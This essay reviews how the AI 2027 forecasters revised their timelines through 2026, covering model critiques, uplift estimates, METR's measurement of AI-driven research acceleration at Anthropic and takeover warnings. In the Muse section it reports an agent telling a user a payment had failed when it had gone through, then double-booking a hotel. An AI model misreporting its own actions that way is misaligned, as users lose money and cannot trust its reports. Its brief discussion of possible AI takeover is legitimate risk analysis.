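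The medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

Lifland added four years to his forecast during 2025, but both men had moved much further before they wrote AI 2027. Lifland's median for AGI was about 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in mid-2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By April 2025 it was 2031. The project inferred a 2018 median of roughly 2070 for Kokotajlo from the 30% chance he gave on Metaculus to human-machine parity by 2040. By 2021 his median was 2029.

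### A critique of the 2025 model

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, went through the code behind the original dates. The model had two versions. One extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other began with a forecast of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, then added time for each remaining gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

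Titotal's main objection concerned the accelerating time-horizon curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. (A caption in AI 2027 gave the figure as 15%, but the model used 10%.) The horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029, whatever its starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

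On the same curve, the definition of a superhuman coder makes little difference to the arrival date. Jurkovic thought such a coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought it would need ten years, which is 80 times as long (a year here is 2,000 working hours). Without counting AI's help with research, Jurkovic's coder would arrive after about 29 months and Lifland's after about 37. If every doubling took 4.5 months instead, the gap would be more than two years, so the choice of curve determined much of the forecast before any data entered the model.

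Titotal also found that the curve fit the past poorly. The model added AI's growing contribution to research on top of every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially, and the accelerating one had two sources of acceleration. When Titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

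METR's graph had only 11 data points, too few to support a model with six or more adjustable parameters. Titotal demonstrated this with two simple curves that fit the points about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves that someone could plausibly defend. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from less than a year to about ten years, or never.

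For the RE-Bench version, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores, but their simulation ignored the result and used dates that each of them had chosen. Lifland said that the fitted curve had informed those choices. Titotal had called the write-up's account of the simulation a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in one of the write-up's tables. Kokotajlo had given this version as his main reason for moving his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025.

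### The reply and the later dates of 2025

The AI Futures Project replied at length in late 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It disagreed with most of the criticisms but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The worst mistake was a bug in how the code increased AI's contribution to research over time. Fixing that bug alone delayed the median arrival date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

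A second critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. The project addressed the problems both critics raised and made a few improvements of its own. With Lifland's settings, these changes moved the time-horizon version's median forecast for a superhuman coder by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The changes involved hardly any new evidence about AI.

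The project stood by the accelerating curve and said it should have given that curve more weight. Its main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI, the doublings must get faster at some point. Lifland added that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquired those skills would improve at many long tasks at once.

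This argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but not when, so it is consistent with an infinite horizon in 2029 or in 2060. Lifland tried to narrow down the timing by estimating how much easier successive doublings become, without first working out what his answers implied for the model. His answers implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the original formula was too aggressive at short horizons, the only ones anyone had measured.

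The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. Titotal thought people were making life decisions based on a "shoddy toy model". Lifland answered that people can't avoid making assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school and refuses to think about AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away, and he thought a flawed model was better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to build a model, but a weaker reason to show its graphs to a million readers who can't see its flaws. Lifland himself had not fully trusted the model, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

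In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast for TED-AI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and "downlift", METR's finding that AI tools had slowed developers down. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August, around the time of a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and to 2030 in November, when he said events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Lifland's move to 2035 that November followed early results from the AI Futures Model, which replaced the original model. When the AI Futures Project released the new model in December, it said the forecast date for full coding automation had moved about three to five years later. A large part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. With less early help from AI, people have to do more of the intervening work at roughly their usual speed,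 so more capable AI takes longer to arrive.

### The earlier dates of spring 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved his AC median about a year and a half earlier. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend than the old one. Three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

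The new results show that the fast growth of 2024 and early 2025 lasted at least another year, though titotal had warned in the critique that it might be a temporary bump. But a steady trend with a shorter doubling time would also explain these results, so they are weak evidence for a curve that reaches infinity.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, or less if later doublings are faster. So perhaps a third of his move came from a new opinion about what the measurements meant rather than from the measurements themselves.

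The AI Futures Project also cited as supporting evidence that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting, both publicly and privately, that research would be automated sooner than the project expected. The project gave these predictions only a little weight, since many other researchers expected automation to take longer.

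Such judgements can be unstable. One forecaster commenting on a forum copy of the AI Futures Project's April update first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers more closely, they decided they were close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, and added that their views weren't "that stable on reflection".

### Three ways of dating an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model forecasts the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. To forecast when an AC will arrive, it also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires. Until August 2026 that estimate came from time horizons. Lifland and colleagues then added two alternatives, acknowledging that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It wasn't clear which horizon corresponded to an AC, or whether any finite horizon did, and people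 strongly disagreed about how much the doubling of time horizons would speed up.

One alternative uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much revenue the company would have when it first achieved an AC. Readers pointed out that a company could sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers, and that competition could hold down revenue even as AI improved.

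Their preferred method uses the current coding uplift of software engineers at AI companies, and its growth rate, to estimate when AI alone could do the full range of coding tasks. Kokotajlo gave this method about half the weight in his combined forecast.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three rely on the same forecast of effective compute and the same person chose the inputs for each. Lifland and colleagues admitted they might have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had already seen the output of a simple uplift model when he chose his uplift inputs.

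Each forecaster then adjusted the combined result. Kokotajlo moved it one month earlier, because slowing AI 2027's schedule to match the actual pace gave mid-2027. Lifland moved it later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He cut the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because unreliable judgement or poor alignment might hold AI back even as its technical skill improved.

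### From 2x to 20x

Lifland and colleagues also published the simple version of the uplift method, which anyone can check by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the gain. With *T* as the doubling time of that gain, the wait for an AC is:

months = *T* × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

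Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, putting AC in May 2028.

His actual median was six months earlier. The full model requires a higher uplift, 32x, which alone would add three or four months to the simple calculation. But it also makes the doublings faster as AI approaches full automation, which has a larger effect.

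Only the present uplift changes in the next table. The two lowest values are the ends of the range from METR's second trial, and 4x is the average from Anthropic's April survey.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The gain in the last row is 75 times the gain in the first, but the dates differ by only about two and a half years, because a 75-fold increase takes only about six doublings. The doubling time affects the date more directly, since the wait is proportional to it. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027 and one of seven months gives February 2029.

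Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time started from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, a group chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25x. About seven months later, the average was 4x. The gain above 1x had risen from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that growth was slower.

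A reader of the August update objected to using uplift to forecast an AC. If AI makes programmers 100 times as fast, a company with no programmers still gets nothing. Uplift compares people who have AI with people who don't, while the definition of an AC depends on what AI can do without people. Another commenter replied that AI was gradually taking over the coding, so uplift was a reasonable proxy for how much remained. The reader answered that building a component for a programmer who has planned it is different from planning it for a manager who can't code. That seems right, so the 20x figure is a guess about when AI will also be able to do the planning. A test in which people who can't program run software projects with AI would measure that ability more directly.

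### Why self-reported uplift may mislead

The Anthropic figures are employees' estimates of their own speed, and developers in METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, overestimated how much AI was helping them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) puts the actual effect of the tools at a 20% slowdown. If that means tasks took 20% longer, uplift was about 0.83x. The simple uplift model can't start from that figure because the gain is negative.

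METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker and colleagues came to consider its data unreliable. The trial lost people who didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long they had spent on any one task.

Researchers therefore had to choose between surveys that probably overstated uplift and a trial that probably understated it. Kokotajlo chose 2x as a compromise between them, and also took into account Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

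Lifland and colleagues argued that overestimates matter less for the doubling time if people exaggerate about as much in each survey. This is partly right. If the true uplift in April 2026 was 2x rather than 4x, the gain still went from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings in seven months. But the September survey covered a small group of heavy users and reported a median, while the April figure was an average, so some of the apparent growth may come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were summarized.

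METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which nobody had to give up AI. Each participant had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is the gain from one model to another, so it can't supply the present uplift that the formula needs. Repeating the test with each new model could show how quickly uplift is growing without relying on people's impressions of their own speed, but METR has so far tried it on only one task.

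Even an accurate measure of coding speed could exaggerate how much more software a company produces. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer, and more of the work came back for revision. AI companies may be better than ordinary firms at removing such obstacles.

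### Old indicators and new judgements

In 2026, the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts partly in response to indicators they had named in advance. Time horizons had been central to their forecasts from the start, and uplift and revenue were both on their February 2026 watch list. When METR's time-horizon trend sped up, they rightly moved their dates earlier. They also deserve credit for moving their dates in both directions, since people who only wanted to defend 2027 would probably not have announced 2030 and 2035.

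The 2025 forecast changes are harder to attribute to advance commitments. They came mainly from fixes to the model and a revised view of how much AI would help research before it had automated coding. METR's slowdown result was new evidence, but the authors hadn't said beforehand how such a result would change their forecasts.

They had not decided in advance how large any update in 2026 would be, either. In August, Kokotajlo moved his AC date about seven months earlier, while revenue growth was still between the two thresholds he had set for the year. He explained the change by citing the three methods and the scenario's pace, and he had set the main inputs to those methods by judgement.

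The gap between the two main forecasters shows how much their forecasts depend on judgement. Kokotajlo's median for an AC was a little over two years earlier than Lifland's in January 2026, about two years earlier in April and 26 months earlier in August. Both men moved their medians in the same direction by similar amounts in response to new evidence, so the gap barely changed. In the AI Futures Project's comments, Lifland guessed that their largest difference outside the model's inputs was one of intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt it was slower. A reader complained that if the two couldn't persuade each other, studying their work was unlikely to persuade anyone else. That is too harsh, because it is informative that both forecasts moved the same way, even though their dates differ.

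The August update also changed what the dates mean. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Until then, the AI Futures Project had never settled whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Its documents implied that the dates allowed for a slowdown, but some of the authors had been assuming there wouldn't be one.

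Adding the condition that nobody intervenes can make a forecast date earlier even if the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. Suppose a forecaster gives an AC a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 if nobody intervenes, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The chance that an AC actually arrives by then is 40%, so the median without the condition is later than November 2027. Some of the authors had already been ignoring slowdowns, so nobody can say how much of the August move came from the new condition.

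The condition usefully separates a question about technology from one about politics, but like the 2025 forecast, it doesn't specify how large a slowdown would excuse a missed date. When the authors moved their forecast again in November 2026, to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" but still didn't quantify "substantial".

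## The November 2026 measurement of AI research speed

The AI 2027 authors changed their forecast in November 2026 mainly because of one piece of evidence from inside Anthropic. On 5 November METR, the research organisation that produces the time-horizon measurements, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Until then, the authors' only evidence about research speed had been surveys, flawed trials and educated guesses.

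### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews with employees and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

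METR relied publicly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. It suggested this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. METR's overall judgement was about 2x, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

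METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". These findings all concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and METR cautioned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

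### What Anthropic withheld

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it isn't necessarily decisive.

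Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, which has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and found that a missing survey answer had been counted as a negative one. Anthropic's next public risk report, in August, put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

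There are also reasons for caution. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests an obvious bias in the estimate. Anthropic was about to sell shares and might have liked to look fast, but it had publicly reported a lower figure and had a safety threshold at 2x.

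### Other readings of the trend line

The public scores are consistent with a cause other than coding agents. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company had therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic might simply have gotten the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning later.

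This explanation fits METR's view that something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It would also explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes other developers. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, whatever started it, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. One Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation appears in the published text only as a redacted "non-AI factor". A second acceleration at OpenAI would be a useful test, because OpenAI has already had its gain from introducing reasoning models.

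The shape of the line is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace, but he thought Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, combined a jump at Mythos with a steeper slope afterwards and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping researchers raised this to 1.69 times.

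dprkay's tentative conclusion was that progress ran at about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. That makes the past year less dramatic but the trend more so, because the pace would still be increasing. dprkay also listed mundane possibilities, including noise and hiring. Of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

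### From 2x to 1.7x

AI 2027 predicts how much AI will speed up research, so its authors needed only the part of the acceleration that AI had caused. Lifland and colleagues put that at 1.7x. The figure follows from taking the index's 1.9x, subtracting the ordinary pace of 1, and crediting AI with 80% of what remains:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

METR's rounder estimate of 2x would give 1.8x by the same formula. The result depends much more on which models and which analysis one chooses:

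| Overall acceleration | Source | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.08x |
| 1.4x | Models from all developers | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | Main AECI estimate | 1.72x |
| 2.9x | Highest alternative analysis | 2.52x |

METR's 1.7x is ahead of the pace AI 2027 predicts for the end of 2026, if algorithms provide about half of AI progress, as the project assumes. The scenario's figure for that date is 1.9x, but it covers only algorithms, while METR's covers AI progress as a whole. Under that assumption, the scenario's 1.9x is equivalent to 1.45x overall, and its 4x for March 2027 is equivalent to 2.5x. An overall pace of 1.7x requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast as usual, which the scenario reaches in about late January 2027.

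That puts the world about three months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues say five months, so the scenario's overall pace must rise more slowly under their conversion than under this simple one. With the 1.4x estimate, AI's contribution would be 1.32x, a level the scenario passes around the middle of 2026, so the world would be a few months behind.

### The revised forecasts

In August, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November at less than 4%. He had thought there was an even chance of a SAR before 2029. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the update expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also called for an industry-wide pause, because they thought companies were not on track to align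 a SAR.

They reached their new dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Ignores any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend employees' estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reports may be too high, but an exponential may be too slow |
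| Extend Anthropic's graph of how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 | Ignores any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much automation there already was a year ago |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes software improvements alone can sustain an explosion |
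| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 | Keeps runs that the model had considered very unlikely |

The dates span more than a year. Most fall in 2027, but their agreement is weak confirmation because so many of the inputs come from Anthropic. The latest date relies on self-reported uplift, and in a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) gave reasons to distrust such reports. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4x to 2x.

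The same survey casts some doubt on the exponential. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If the gain above 1 kept growing at that rate, the multiplier would be about 4.3 in March 2027, but they forecast 2.5. They may have been too cautious, as most forecasters of AI progress have been lately.

The earliest date has a different problem, because it relies on rare runs of the model. In most runs that reach 1.7x by November, AI chooses research directions about as well as a median human researcher by September 2026. The probability of reaching 1.7x by November is below 4%, so if it happens, one of those runs may be right, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2x in May. This moved the date later because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the runs that met this requirement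 than in most runs that reached 1.7x.

They suspected that the model was wrong and examined its inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One leading possibility was that coding by AI close to being an Automated Coder helps research more than the model assumed. If so, the November revision partly reverses the December 2025 revision, in which the project assumed less early help from AI.

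### How much faster researchers would have to work

The 1.7x is easy to confuse with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, which Kokotajlo had considered in August. That estimate was also 1.7x but described the productivity of research labour. Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires a much larger increase in labour productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the speed of overall progress would require. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

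Training compute was growing no faster than before, so better algorithms had to account for the whole increase. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they normally provide half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they provide two thirds. Cotra used a range of 2–3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that:

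speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its usual path, labour must grow by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4–9x. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift needed today was 10x, which she compared to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

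Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. Cotra found the match surprisingly good, but the staff figure is self-reported and her 4–9x depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for two thirds of discovery instead of half, that range would fall to about 3–5x.

Cotra then considered what would happen if more capable AI kept making researchers faster. Her extrapolation, which she called naive, reached superintelligence within a year. It assumes that the acceleration compounds.

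### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He takes METR's estimate as strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second.

For progress to keep accelerating, more capable AI must provide much more research labour, the extra labour must add to total research effort, and the extra effort must produce more capable AI. Davidson now thinks capability gains add much more labour than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour helps when computing power for experiments is limited. An effect that is strong at today's pace could still level off at several times that pace.

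In the first version of *Updates from METR report*, on 12 November, Davidson concluded that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. By 18 November he had softened this, writing only that it counted against the most extreme of them. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several specific ones.

Davidson also noted that if progress doubled without much help from AI, each unit of research effort probably produced more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast. This is awkward for sceptics because it would make a feedback loop stronger once AI did supply the labour. He still thought the outcome could go either way and was less bullish than the AI Futures Project. His toy model gives superintelligence in about a year only if software improvements can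 sustain an explosion, which he considers unsettled.

### Whether people should have been surprised

Mowshowitz thought it was a mistake to be surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but worried that some people were now going too far. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

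His complaint is only partly fair. METR had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, so it made sense to give more weight to outsiders with access to the data than to the company's own statements. But a single estimate with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x should not have overturned a forecast so completely. The 4% in August was probably too confident, especially since the authors had just acknowledged that their evidence on uplift was poor.

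Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, went further. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. A takeover is a different event from the arrival of a SAR. The warning is also hard to grade, because it only called a takeover possible, and a year without one wouldn't show that it was wrong.

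### A redacted measurement as a shared sign

Neither author group had said in advance what research speed would change its mind, but Anthropic had set a threshold for itself. Its July 2026 safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. The company said in its stock-market filing that it might be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

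The threshold is relevant to a prediction in the joint essay of November 2025. Both groups expected AI to speed up research before strong AGI arrived, but not dramatically. By Anthropic's definition, METR's central estimate means this prediction has failed or is about to. But the two groups never defined "dramatically", so either could reasonably reject a definition that a company wrote later for another purpose.

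METR's estimate also distinguishes between the two views less clearly than the reaction to it suggests, because such a result was very unlikely even under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. The original AI 2027 scenario did much better. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probability, and their thesis allows methods to improve quickly on well-specified tasks. They conceded only that they were more likely to be wrong if AI developers achieved recursive self-improvement. It is not clear that developers have done so, since AI cannot yet work on the most important parts of training by itself.

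The AI 2027 authors were willing to revise their forecasts on METR's word, and they have good reason to trust its work. Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to accept it as the only judge. Cotra, who argued against Narayanan in 2025 that progress would be faster, now works at METR, as does Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast behind AI 2027. These connections don't make the estimate wrong, but they make it harder for sceptics to accept without seeing the hidden evidence.

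Some evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models and found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Outsiders can check such tests more easily, but the tests can't show how fast a company's own research is moving. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. It would be simpler for Anthropic to let a reviewer chosen by Narayanan and Kapoor read the unredacted version, after both groups had written down what finding would change their minds.

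## Whether the normal-technology signs have appeared, and how their authors answered

METR's estimate describes what is happening inside one AI company, while most of the signs Narayanan accepted in April 2025 concern what AI can do for everyone else. The best known, which has a deadline of the end of 2026, is a general personal assistant that works well enough for him to want to use it. Judging each sign requires comparing his words with the published evidence.

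### Muse and Dots

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can shop, send emails and plan trips, as Bell reported in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (2026). OpenAI launched Dots at the end of the month. OpenAI says Dots can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each user gets one Dot, which works on its own virtual computer in the cloud and asks permission before it uses other tools.

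Both are easy to start using. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) confirmed after a few days of testing that Muse took very little learning. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026), who had been slow to warm to AI, liked not having to face a blank page or study how to write prompts. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees described using a Dot more and more in the days after the launch, but could connect it to only one Mac at a time and couldn't search the ever-longer conversation with it.

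Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported. That is roughly 3% of the two countries' population, but many account holders may rarely use it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for Dots, which it did not open to subscribers paying $20 a month until 2 December, according to Fortune.

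The evidence on reliability is worse. A Dot stumbled during its live launch demonstration, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026). A journalist at The Information asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in California. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of the article, Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse supplied a confirmation number, but it had booked the stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one room to prevent a second bill of about $400. In the joint essay, the two groups had imagined an AI that failed to book a flight and then reported success. Muse instead reported that a successful payment had failed, a mistake that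 can cost the user more.

Two embarrassing errors and three friendly reviews don't establish a failure rate. Still, Sataua found in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026) that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, and the hotel booking suggests their distrust is reasonable.

Muse and Dots arrived before the deadline, handle many kinds of errand and need little setup. That covers most of what Cotra described, so the sign is at least partly met. The rest depends on whether Narayanan wants to use either of them, which he doesn't appear to have said publicly. If he decides they fall short, he can fairly point to unreliability, one of the barriers he listed in 2025. But ChatGPT agent struggled to find users in July 2025, and Muse gained its 10 million accounts little more than a year later. That is quick if, as the speed-limit argument holds,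 this kind of product should improve only as fast as cautious customers allow.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

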